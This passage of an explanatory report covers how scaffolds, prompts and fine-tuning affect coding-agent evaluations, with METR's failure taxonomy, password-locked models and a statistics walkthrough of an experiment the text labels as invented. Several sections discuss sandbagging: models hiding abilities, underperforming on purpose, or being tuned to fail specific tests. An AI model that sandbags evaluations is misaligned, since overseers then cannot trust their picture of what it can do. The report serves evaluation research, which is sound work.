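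OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the likely mechanism in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages, so the model had to work out the same game repeatedly. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score and gives only the combined effect of the two settings, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this explanation.

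In the invoice repository, an agent could similarly lose its plan to use the tested date parser. The trajectory would show that the parser had appeared, and a researcher could easily blame the model for ignoring it.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness.

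### Telling an agent that a task can be done

A prompt can also greatly change an overall score. In June 2026, researchers asked agents to discover a hidden judge's taste in poems. Each agent wrote instructions for another model, which produced the poems, and the agent could request a limited number of scores from the judge. With a budget of 1,000 scores, GPT-5.5 achieved 0.133 on the researchers' scale, and 0.412 when the prompt said that the task was learnable.

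The researchers divided performance into efficiency and propensity. Efficiency is how much the agent improves per score it requests, and propensity is how many scores it requests before it stops. Roughly,

improvement ≈ efficiency × scores used.

This is a narrower sense of "propensity" than usual. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, the prompt raised efficiency but not the number of scores used. The agent spent about 1.3 times as many tokens, which suggests it thought more about each result.

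The researchers then gave the agent a budget of 10,000 scores and tried to make it continue for longer. One scaffold intercepted every final submission and prompted the agent to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs with this scaffold, the agent eventually said it had run out of useful ideas or reached its limit, and it stopped requesting scores with more than half the budget left on average. Another scaffold did not let the agent finish until it had used 95% of the budget. The agent then used the remainder to rescore instructions it had already tested, in large batches.

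Starting over with a fresh context worked better, and frequent compaction also helped. Whenever an agent submitted, the scaffold replaced it with a new one, which received the best instructions so far, a summary and all the saved results. In the "work harder" loop, the agent still had its long record of failed attempts and its own claims that nothing more could be done, which may have led it to repeat that conclusion. The new agent had the useful results without most of that record. Fresh contexts also helped when agents were already using nearly the whole budget, so they must have raised efficiency as well as propensity.

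The statement that the task was learnable encouraged the agent, but it also revealed roughly what score was possible and that a middling score was far from the best. A user with a real problem often wouldn't know this. A comparable hint for a coding agent might be that a short fix exists. The experiment shows that GPT-5.5 could do much better than it did by default, but part of the gain may come from the extra information.

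### Rewording the task statement

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of wording alone on 381 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.4 rewrote the formal issue reports in the casual style of real requests to coding agents, keeping all the technical details. The researchers then tested two DeepSeek V4 and two MiMo V2.5 models in mini-SWE-agent, with three runs per condition.

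For bug fixes, the casual versions changed the solve rate by between −1.6 and +0.9 points, averaging zero. For feature requests, the change ranged from −3.9 to +0.7 points, averaging −1.8. None of these changes was statistically significant.

Leaving information out of the task statements had a larger effect. In real requests, 88% of users state only the problem, sometimes with minor details such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark's issue reports. When Kim and colleagues shortened the tasks to match, all seven models in their main test scored lower, by an average of 6.4 points. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth to second place, so the choice of task statements can also change how models rank.

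For bug fixes, the most valuable information was the desired behaviour. Removing it lowered the solve rate by about 8 points, while removing the steps to reproduce the bug and details of the user's system had no consistent effect. In the invoice repository, the desired behaviour is that the importer should read 03/04/2026 as 3 April. If the agent is told only that the importer reads it as 4 March, it has to work out from the repository or the data that this supplier writes the day first.

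Some of that 8-point loss may be unavoidable. If neither the request nor the repository specifies the correct result, even a perfect agent could only guess what the tests check for. Most agents took slightly more steps when they had less information, but the extra steps didn't make up for the loss. Kim and colleagues didn't test the strongest models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which might recover more of the missing information from the code.

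The effect of wording may also depend on the scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study by Mahmud and colleagues (2026) in which the model most robust to rewritten tasks in mini-SWE-agent was not the most robust in OpenCode. A ranking of models by robustness to rewording therefore may not carry over to another scaffold.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) changed familiar cues in the repository instead of the task statement, and agents solved fewer issues and spent more effort exploring. An agent may therefore still be relying on a repository it remembers from training even if rewording the task has little effect.

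### What makes an effect large

Tools have a large effect when the model can't do part of the work without them, as with gpt-oss-120b and the editing tool in SWE-agent. But in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well with only a shell as with dedicated tools for reading, searching and editing. Tools can also interfere with scoring. Pi and OpenCode used a different version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, than the grader did, and this crashed the grader in 13 runs.

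Rules about when to stop matter most for slow or open-ended work. In the same study, mini-SWE-agent ended any command after 30 seconds, so agents had to run longer jobs in the background and wait for them. The Terminal-Bench analysis in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists stopping rules among the likely reasons GPT-5 did better in Codex, although it can't separate their effect from that of the other differences. Scaffolds can also affect whether an agent submits anything. Across the Qwen Code releases, the share of tasks in which the agent produced a patch ranged from 52% to 94%.

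Context management matters when a run outgrows the context window, or when the scaffold discards reasoning that the model still needs. Many SWE-bench issues don't seem to require runs that long. As *What Does a Harness Buy?* notes, mini-SWE-agent has no context management, yet it performs about as well as more elaborate scaffolds in several of the comparisons above. A scaffold feature that makes no difference on a short bug fix could still be essential in a day-long session.

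The effect of a scaffold also depends on the model family. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that companies can gain an advantage by training a model in their own scaffold and then adapting the scaffold to the model. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of HAL's benchmarks, but METR saw no such advantage for Opus 4.5.

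Finally, the effect depends on the task, so two scaffolds can have the same average score and still solve different issues. In *Continue or Restart?*, the Qwen3.5 runs had similar rankings of easy and hard tasks in both scaffolds, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings), but many tasks were still much easier in one scaffold than in the other. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites an analysis by Srinivasan (2026) in which the overall difference between agents explained less than 3% of the variation in results, while the match between agent and task explained 7% to 23%.

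## How can one tell a missing ability from one that was not elicited?

One valid success shows that a model has an ability under at least one set of conditions, while failures show only that the model didn't succeed under the conditions tried so far. In the study of contribution rules by Yang, He and Zhou, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex rarely ran a project's required checks, but it always did so after a message naming the rule it had broken.

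A claim that a model lacks an ability depends on how hard someone looked for the ability and whether the same search would have found it if the model had it.

### What zero successes rule out

Suppose an agent leaves out the changelog entry in all of n independent runs in the invoice repository. If its true success rate is p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

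(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 20 failures, the success rate could still be as high as about 14%. After 100 failures, it could be about 3%, which a developer who runs the agent once can ignore but an evaluator worried about misuse can't, because a misuser may run the agent hundreds of times.

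The bound on the success rate applies only to the prompt, scaffold, settings and tasks that the runs sampled. A thousand failures with a prompt that never mentions project rules put no limit on the success rate with a prompt that does mention them. If the scaffold cuts off the end of every task statement, extra runs repeat the same fault. The bound then shrinks towards zero while the model's ability remains unknown.

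Pooling repeated runs from several tasks can also make the bound look tighter than it is. If an agent fails ten times on each of ten repositories, the 100 failures would give a limit of 3% if they were independent. But agents often pass or fail a given task every time, as they did on most of Khatri's tasks with context files. Ten runs on one repository then provide little more evidence than one run, and the limit on the share of similar repositories where the agent would succeed is closer to 26%, the value for ten independent runs.

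A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls it "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the cause could be random variation in the output, ambiguous wording or a mistake in reading the model's answer. The paper instead looks for a consistent pattern across groups of test items with similar conditions.

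### When a success doesn't count

A success is evidence of an ability only if the ability produced it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised the answers for these vases, or he may be sorting them by their condition, which happens to match whether they are genuine. Their example for a language model is a prompt that tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the right answer without doing the addition.

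They propose testing this by changing the input in two ways. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer of a model that adds, but rephrasing the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" shouldn't. In the invoice repository, an evaluator could rename the date parser. An agent that read the file would use the new name, while one that remembered a public version of the project from training would probably use the old one. Rewording an unrelated comment shouldn't change which name either agent uses.

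METR also lists signs of memorisation that an evaluator can look for in a trajectory, such as long verbatim quotations from existing solutions, or a high score from an agent that shows little understanding of the task. It doesn't treat a surprisingly high score alone as sufficient evidence.

### METR's procedure for sorting failures

METR's 2024 guidelines describe how to examine failures systematically. Evaluators begin with basic elicitation: they train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it a command line, room to reason and a way to manage long tasks. They then read the failed runs on a set of development tasks, sort the failures into three types, and fix what they can before the final test.

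| Type | What defines it | Examples | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix works on nearly all tasks | The agent waits for approval from a user who isn't there; it submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Repair and rerun, or count as a success |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix works here but may do harm elsewhere | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Repair, or leave as a failure after a reasonable attempt on the development tasks |
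| Real | No obvious fix exists | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it forgets the goal | Leave as a failure after a good-faith attempt on the development tasks |

METR gives three tests for whether a bad habit is spurious: an attentive person without special knowledge of the task can spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to identify it with high accuracy, and it recurs in mostly the same direction. The last test makes sense because a single instruction can offset a consistent error. For example, a sentence in the prompt can correct an agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are, but not one that overestimates some and underestimates others.

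According to METR, low success on relatively easy tasks can also indicate poor elicitation. An agent that repairs a complicated date parser but never adds a line to a changelog would fit that description.

An agent might write a second date parser without ever opening the file that contains the existing one. How METR would classify this failure depends on its cause. If the agent's search tool crashed, the failure is spurious. It is also spurious if the agent gave up early with plenty of budget left, and GPT-5.5 did something close to this in Qin and Xie's pilot. If the tool worked but the agent guessed instead of looking, METR would call that a tradeoff, because an agent that looks up everything wastes effort on things it already knows. If the agent searched thoroughly but missed the parser because its file name was misleading, the only remedy might be a hint about this repository, and METR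 would count the failure as real.

One agent opened a file containing a parser but later wrote its own. The trajectory can show whether the existing parser was still in the context window when the agent wrote the new one. If the scaffold had replaced it with a summary, the failure is a tradeoff, since summaries save space on other tasks. If the text was still there, METR would class the failure as real.

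The last agent misread the parser and concluded that it handles only month-first dates. If the agent had the whole function in context, this is a reasoning error and therefore a real failure. But the file viewer may have returned only the first 200 lines and cut off the day-first code. METR lists losing information through truncation as a tradeoff.

The finished code could be identical in all these cases, so evaluators need the trajectories to classify them. Even with the trajectories, "real" means only that evaluators found no obvious fix, not that the model lacks the ability. METR says the cause may be insufficiently sophisticated tools or scaffolding, and a team with more time or a better scaffold might find a fix. METR had also not tested the categories.

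### When help becomes the answer

A hint can reveal an ability the agent already has or make that ability unnecessary. METR distinguishes the two cases by whether the same text would be useful in the prompt for every task. Today's date and an explanation of how the scaffold's tools work meet this test, but a fact that helps with only one task does not.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a different criterion. Under it, a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets the model to exhibit it, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional translator but can't supply a French–English dictionary.

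These criteria can give different results. The hint "The date parser is in `dates.py`" is specific to one repository, so it fails METR's test. But it doesn't help the agent call the parser correctly, so under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition it is a reasonable prompt for testing that skill, though not for testing whether the agent can find the parser. Whether a hint supplies the answer therefore depends on which ability the evaluator wants to measure.

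The mildest intervention is a general instruction, such as "Look for existing helpers before writing new code". If the agent then finds and uses the parser, it already had the ability and the ordinary prompt failed to elicit it. If nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that the ability is missing, because the model may not have acted on the instruction, as often happened with gpt-oss-120b and the planted solutions.

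If the prompt names the parser's location, a success shows only that the agent can use the parser once directed to it. Pasting the code into the prompt also ensures that the code is in the agent's context. An agent that still writes its own parser may have misread the pasted one, or it may have preferred its own design. The evaluator can then tell the agent to call the pasted function. If it does so correctly, it had the skill to use the function but had not chosen to. But the prompt has now supplied both the code and the decision to reuse it, so this last test shows only whether the agent can write a function call.

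Allowing more attempts avoids this problem because it gives the agent no extra information, but it lets the agent succeed by luck. An agent that guesses at random whether a function leaks data will be right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). Success within several attempts is much better evidence of ability when a correct answer is hard to produce by accident, as with a working patch.

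*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accounts for luck by setting two thresholds for the probability that a model solves a task. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible, and above the higher one, the model succeeds reliably enough to rule out "lucky guesses". An agent that writes the changelog entry in 3 of 100 runs would probably fall between the two. METR treats large swings between runs of the same task as a warning. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 could mean that the agent sometimes guesses well, that the task is ambiguous, or that the scaffold sometimes crashes.

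### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, can succeed where every prompt has failed, but it also changes the model. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned model as a different model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the original. That evidence is stronger when less training was needed, since a few examples are unlikely to teach a complex skill from nothing.

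*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model had to learn. A model with a latent ability can have the same score before training as a model without it, and both can improve with more data, but training adds a different amount of information to each.

Their measure starts from the model's loss on an example, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is the number of bits needed to encode that answer using the model's predictions, so it is small when the model already expected it. The researchers train the model on n examples in turn and record each loss ℓ_i before the model learns from that example. If L is the final model's average loss on new examples, the excess description length is

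EDL = (ℓ_1 + ℓ_2 + … + ℓ_n) − n × L.

It adds up how much worse the model's predictions were during training than at the end.

Suppose two models both start at a loss of 3 bits and end at 0.5 bits after 100 examples. One drops to 0.5 after the first two examples, so its EDL is (2 × 3 + 98 × 0.5) − 100 × 0.5 = 5 bits. The other improves steadily, with an average loss of 1.75 bits, so its EDL is 175 − 50 = 125 bits. The second model absorbed 25 times as much information, even though the two models' losses were identical before and after training. Training probably elicited an ability that the first model already had, but taught the second model a new one.

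Very little training can be enough to elicit an ability if the model is unsure only about what the evaluator wants. Donoway and colleagues give the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which both "4" and "a simple addition problem" are correct responses. One demonstration shows the model which kind of response to give, and it can then use what it already knows about arithmetic.

If a task requires ten separate concepts and each training example covers one at random, covering all ten takes about 29 examples on average. Until then, the model can't handle the whole task. Donoway and colleagues expect the information gained per example to rise as the model approaches full coverage, and they treat such a rise as a sign of teaching rather than elicitation.

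The measure depends on the training algorithm, so researchers can compare two models fairly only if they train both in the same way. Models also learn the format of an answer quickly, which can look like an ability suddenly appearing, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. Their paper supports the measure with proofs and simplified models, and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

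Another approach is to compare the model with others that probably lack the ability. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes only a random fraction of a model's parameters, usually for 100 steps, and scores how strongly the behaviour appears every 10 steps. It divides this score by the one the model reaches when all its parameters can change, then repeats the procedure on control models of similar size. If the tested model needs far fewer adjustable parameters than the controls, the behaviour was probably already present. If the controls learn it just as easily, the behaviour may just be easy to teach. The comparison relies on the controls lacking the behaviour, which researchers believe but can't be certain of.

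A control would be particularly important for a changelog entry, because any competent coding model might learn to write one after a couple of demonstrations. Fast learning alone therefore wouldn't show that this model already knew how.

### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers can test an elicitation method on a model in which they have deliberately hidden an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password.

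The programming experiments used a version of Deepseek-Coder with 7 billion parameters, which imitated the far weaker Pythia-1B when locked. Other experiments covered mathematics, explanations of errors in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer provides much less information than a whole program.

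Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others as well, even when each subject had its own password. But training on problems from a subject that had never been locked was not very effective. Poor demonstrations also limited the results. Models trained on Llama-7B's answers did better than Llama-7B, but often remained far below their own performance with the password.

When the researchers had no demonstrations but could check answers, they used reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so well that it almost never produced a correct solution to learn from. An agent that never reuses existing code would pose the same difficulty, since there would be no reuse for training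 to reward.

These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and newer work is less encouraging about fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared standard elicitation methods on models whose ability had been hidden in different ways. Some models were prompted to underperform. Others came from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) and were either password-locked or "circuit-broken", meaning that training had disrupted the internal processing behind good answers.

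The table shows accuracy in percent, and the scores are comparable only within a row. The first two rows show MMLU results. "Opening supplied" means that the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer.

| Model | How the ability was hidden | Five examples in the prompt | Opening supplied | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | Instruction to underperform | 16 | 31 | 68 |
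| Qwen3-32B | Instruction to underperform | 73 | 68 | 64 |
| Mistral, base version | Password | 58 | 57 | 28 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Password | 51 | 50 | 18 |
| Mistral, base version | Circuit-breaking | 27 | 61 | 58 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | Circuit-breaking | 28 | 25 | 29 |

No elicitation method worked best in every case. Without elicitation, Mistral-24B and Qwen3-32B scored 24% and 27% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing among four options. Five examples in the prompt raised Qwen's score to 73% but lowered Mistral's to 16%. An evaluator who tried only this method would have concluded that Mistral-24B didn't know the answers, although fine-tuning raised its score to 68%. An evaluator who relied only on fine-tuning would have made the opposite mistake with the password-locked models.

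This partly conflicts with the success of fine-tuning in the earlier study. The number of demonstrations may explain the difference. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions, while Niyigaba and colleagues describe fine-tuning as learning from a small number of demonstrations and mention sets of four and sixteen. Niyigaba and colleagues' fine-tuning results also varied widely between trials.

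Failure to elicit an ability is much stronger evidence that the model lacks it if several different methods have failed and the same methods work on a comparable model known to have the ability. METR suggests a similar check for whole evaluations, in which evaluators run the entire procedure on a password-locked model and see whether the lock lowers the final score. If it does, their elicitation could miss a hidden ability in other models too.

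Passing this check wouldn't prove that the method finds every ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a password lock can follow one simple rule, whereas an ordinary failure may depend on the context in complicated ways. They also trained the models specifically in the skills they then hid, which may have made those skills unusually easy to recover. The models only had to answer questions or write short programs, rather than find a helper function in a large repository, remember it for 50 steps and decide to use it.

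### Deliberate underperformance

A model may also have an ability and hold it back on purpose. This is known as sandbagging, which Niyigaba and colleagues define as strategic underperformance during evaluation and distinguish from ordinary failure and from refusals for safety reasons. A developer can cause sandbagging through training or instructions, but it can also arise from a model's own learned objectives. Niyigaba and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which models underperformed without being explicitly told to.

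This possibility weakens conclusions drawn from trajectories, since people who read one to find the cause of a failure normally assume that the agent made an honest attempt. METR cites it as one reason for evaluators to do their own elicitation, because a developer could have adjusted a model to fail specific tests while keeping most of the relevant ability.

Underperformance is strategic only if it depends on the situation. An agent that leaves out changelog entries both in tests and in ordinary work has more likely overlooked the rule requiring them than left them out strategically.

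### What it means to have a capability

All these methods assume some idea of what a capability is. Harding and Sharadin start from a view that they think most practitioners hold, which is that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some set of conditions. They object that this would include coincidental successes, like the answer 57. Their own account adds a condition:

A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained as aimed at X.

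They use "trying" as shorthand for the "if" clause, without claiming that models have intentions. For example, a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests through safety training tries to fulfil them less often, but may succeed as often as before when it does try. They also suggest that examples in a prompt can get a model to try the right task, while asking it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

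To apply the account, an evaluator runs many test items under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs in which the model wasn't trying, and checks how reliably it succeeds in the rest. Suppose an agent attempts a changelog entry in 10 of 100 runs and gets it right in 9. Its overall success rate is 9%, but its rate when it tries is 90%, so it fails mainly because it doesn't try. But with only ten attempts, the 95% interval for the 90% rate runs from about 56% to almost 100%. The agent may also have attempted only the easier entries. Harding and Sharadin accept that the evidence weakens as the evaluator discards more outputs.

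Their account also depends on what counts as "the model". They identify it with its architecture and parameters, and treat the prompt and most scaffolding as background conditions. But they think it is sensible to count anything fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, and that a very complex scaffold can create a new model. For coding agents, this means "Can GPT-5.5 find the parser?" and "Can Codex with GPT-5.5 find the parser?" are separate questions. A missing or broken search tool in the scaffold could make the answer to the second question no without changing the answer to the first.

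A fair comparison of two models may therefore need different prompts and scaffolds for each. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions that suit it best, as long as these don't supply the answer. This is a reasonable way to compare what models can do, but it is less useful to a developer who has already chosen a scaffold and wants to know which model works better in it.

One objection concerns a model that never tries to do X. If safety training worked so well that no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech, it would seem odd to say that the model is able to produce it, even though "it would succeed if it tried" might still be true. Philosophers have long raised such cases against similar accounts of human ability. Harding and Sharadin offer a possible reply, borrowed from Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that the model have some action practically available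 to it that would result in X.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model was trying. Behaviour alone can't separate two explanations that predict the same output in every situation. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input changes the correct answer, so half of the proposed test can't be used. Harding and Sharadin think researchers may have to examine a model's internal processing in such cases.

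Their account has a more specific problem with noticing. An agent can't try to report the card numbers in the log if it hasn't noticed them. An evaluator who discards every run without an attempt would therefore discard every run in which the agent failed to notice them, and would conclude that it reports such problems reliably. One way to avoid this is to define the ability as finding security flaws on request. An agent reviewing code for flaws is clearly trying to find them, so any it misses count as failures. How often it notices flaws during other work is then a separate question about propensity.

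## What would a sound test of an agent's context use look like?

A good test would give an agent the same tasks under several prompts, each offering more help than the last, and record whether the useful information reached the agent and whether the agent used it. All the results in the experiment below are invented to show how to design and interpret such a test.

### One hundred tasks and four prompts

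A researcher collects 100 repository tasks like the date bug in the invoice importer. Each repository contains one helper function that would do part of the work, in a file that the task statement doesn't name. The agent attempts every task once with each of four prompts, while the model, scaffold and tools stay the same.

| Prompt | Addition to the task statement | Tasks where the helper surfaced | Tasks where the agent used it |
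|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | 60 | 20 |
| General advice | "Look for existing code before writing your own" | 75 | 45 |
| File named | The path of the helper's file | 100 | 80 |
| Helper pasted | The helper's full text | 100 | 90 |

A directory listing that shows only the file name doesn't count as surfacing the helper function. The agent counts as using the function if its finished code calls it and passes the functional tests.

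Developers should first solve each task with the helper to confirm that it fits. Researchers should then rename the helpers, in case the model learned the original names in training. They should also remove later commits, because an agent could copy the accepted patch from them and call the right helper without recognising it. NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to close loopholes in their tasks and to review transcripts for cheating.

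### What each difference supports

With the default prompt, the agent found the helper in 60% of tasks and used it in 33% of those, or 20% of all tasks. With the general advice, it found the helper in 75% of tasks and used it in 60% of those, or 45% of all tasks.

If only the surfacing rate had risen, overall use would have been 0.75 × 0.33 = 25%. If only the rate of use after surfacing had risen, overall use would have been 0.60 × 0.60 = 36%. More frequent surfacing therefore accounts for 5 to 9 of the 25 points gained, depending on which change is counted first, and more frequent use after surfacing accounts for the other 16 to 20. Even a perfect search tool would raise overall use only to about 33% if the rate of use after surfacing stayed the same.

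The 33% and the 60% come from different sets of tasks, and the tasks where the helper surfaced only with the advice may have been easier. Suppose that, with the advice, the helper surfaced in the original 60 tasks and 15 new ones, and the agent used it in all 15. The agent would then have used it in 30 of the original 60, or 50%, still well above 33%. The researcher can check whether easier tasks explain the higher rate by comparing only tasks where the helper surfaced under both prompts.

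Because the advice contains no facts about any particular repository, the 25-point gain is good evidence that the agent could already find and use many of these helpers but tended not to.

Naming the file adds another 35 points, but the agent then no longer has to find the file and may infer that it should use it. Pasting the text adds 10 points, perhaps because the agent sometimes read only part of the file.

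A different agent might use the helper in 20, 22, 25 and 30 tasks under the same four prompts. Under the last prompt, this agent has the helper's text in every run but uses it in only 30, so better search would hardly help. It may be unable to recognise that the helper fits the task, or to adapt it. The tasks are probably not faulty, because the first agent succeeded in 90 of them.

The second agent might also prefer to write its own code. If it succeeds on 95 tasks when the prompt tells it to call the pasted function, the low count came mostly from its choices. If it succeeds on only 35, it probably lacks an ability the tasks require, at least in this scaffold.

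### Comparing two prompts task by task

Since the first agent attempted the same 100 tasks with both prompts, the researcher can compare the two results for each task.

| | Used with advice | Not used with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Used with default prompt | 15 | 5 |
| Not used with default prompt | 30 | 50 |

The 15 tasks where the agent used the helper both times and the 50 where it never did provide no evidence about which prompt is better. In the other 35, the advice gained 30 tasks and lost 5. If the advice made no difference, gains and losses would be equally likely, and about half of the 35 would go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the data depart from this:

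χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost) = (30 − 5)² / (30 + 5) = 17.9

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 17.9 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002.

The researcher also needs a confidence interval to estimate the size of the effect, because the test doesn't show it. Here the interval runs from about 14 to 36 points. Treating the paired results as two separate groups of 100 tasks would have increased the margin of error from 10.5 to 12.5 points.

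For the second agent, the advice raised use from 20 tasks to 22. Suppose it gained 9 tasks and lost 7. The statistic is then 4/16 = 0.25, which is far from significant but doesn't prove that the advice had no effect. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10, and a 10-point gain would mean that the agent used helpers 50% more often. To claim that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test like Khatri's, with the margin fixed in advance.

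The researcher can estimate beforehand how many tasks the experiment needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, the number is roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × s / d²,

where s is the share of tasks whose result changes between the two prompts. If 16% of tasks change, as with the second agent, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 125 tasks and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 500.

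### More runs or more tasks?

If the agent runs each task only once, a count of 20 tasks in which it used the helper is ambiguous. It might use the helper every time in those 20 tasks and never in the rest, or one time in five in every task. In the first case, the researcher should ask what is special about those 20 tasks. In the second, the agent can evidently use any of the helpers but seldom does. Only repeated runs can distinguish the two. Repetition is still necessary with the model's temperature set to zero, since outputs can vary with how the provider batches requests.

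Adding tasks is usually a more efficient way to estimate the average effect than repeating runs on the same tasks. Suppose half of the variance in the first agent's results comes from chance differences between runs and half from real differences between tasks. Running each task five times instead of once would reduce the margin of error from 10.5 points to about 8, but would take five times as many runs. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to about 7.4 with only twice as many runs.

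Five runs on each of 100 tasks are not equivalent to 500 independent tasks. The researcher should average the runs for each task before comparing the averages, or use a statistical model that gives each task its own difficulty. NIST recommends such models and found that they often quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of items from accuracy on the wider population of similar items. Extra runs on the same tasks can make the estimate for the fixed set almost exact. They also make the estimate for the wider population more precise, but reducing the uncertainty that comes from differences between tasks requires more tasks, preferably from more repositories.

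### Ruling out other explanations

Any added text might change what an agent does. In Qin and Xie's pilot, GPT-5.5 searched more and found more relevant files when it was given randomly chosen irrelevant files. The experiment therefore needs a condition in which the prompt contains an irrelevant file of the same length as the helper. If the first agent uses the helper in 35 tasks in that condition, then 15 of the 70 points it gained from the pasted helper may not be due to the helper's content.

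The general advice needs a similar control, such as a sentence of the same length that doesn't mention existing code. "Work carefully and check your result before you finish" would be a strict control, because it also encourages effort. If it increases use of the helper as much as the advice does, the agent needed encouragement to work harder rather than a reminder to reuse code.

The researcher should also write the advice in several ways. If five wordings lead the agent to use the helper in 43 to 47 tasks each, the advice itself probably matters. If the counts are 20, 22, 45, 68 and 70, the average is still 45, but the result depends mostly on the wording.

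Picking the best wording on the same tasks that produce the final result would exaggerate its effect. If chance moves each wording's score by about 3 points, the best of 20 equally good wordings will typically look 5 or 6 points better than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group representing nine countries and the European Union, calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Following the UK's AI Security Institute, it recommends three separate sets of tasks:

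- two to five tasks for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the tasks for tuning prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final evaluation, which nobody looks at during tuning

The percentages are a rule of thumb. Following them, keeping 100 tasks for the final evaluation would require about 400 in total, but a few dozen may be enough for tuning one sentence of advice. Tasks from the same repository should stay in the same set, so that a prompt isn't tuned to a project that also appears in the final test.

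All conditions should have the same token limit, set high enough that few runs reach it. With a low limit, advice to search could make the agent run out of tokens before it finishes the fix. If the advice makes the agent use 40% more tokens under the same limit, a fair comparison would include the default prompt at a higher reasoning setting that uses about as many tokens.

The researcher should also run the conditions in random order over the same period. Providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, so a change on their side could look like an effect of the prompt if each condition ran on a different day.

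### Code that the agent should leave alone

An agent that reuses every function it sees would score well on all 100 tasks, so the test also needs tasks where the existing code looks suitable but isn't, such as an outdated date parser that gets some formats wrong. Suppose the first agent uses the unsuitable code in 4% of these tasks with the default prompt and in 15% with the general advice.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people distinguish a signal from noise, offers a way to combine the two rates:

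d′ = z(correct use) − z(wrong use)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With the default prompt, d′ = −0.84 − (−1.75) = 0.91. With the advice, d′ = −0.13 − (−1.04) = 0.91. The advice made the agent more likely to reuse code but no better at telling good code from bad. If wrong use had stayed at 4%, d′ would have risen to 1.63.

Whether the advice is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. A duplicate date parser is a nuisance to maintain, but an outdated one could put the wrong due date on an invoice.

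### Planning and cost

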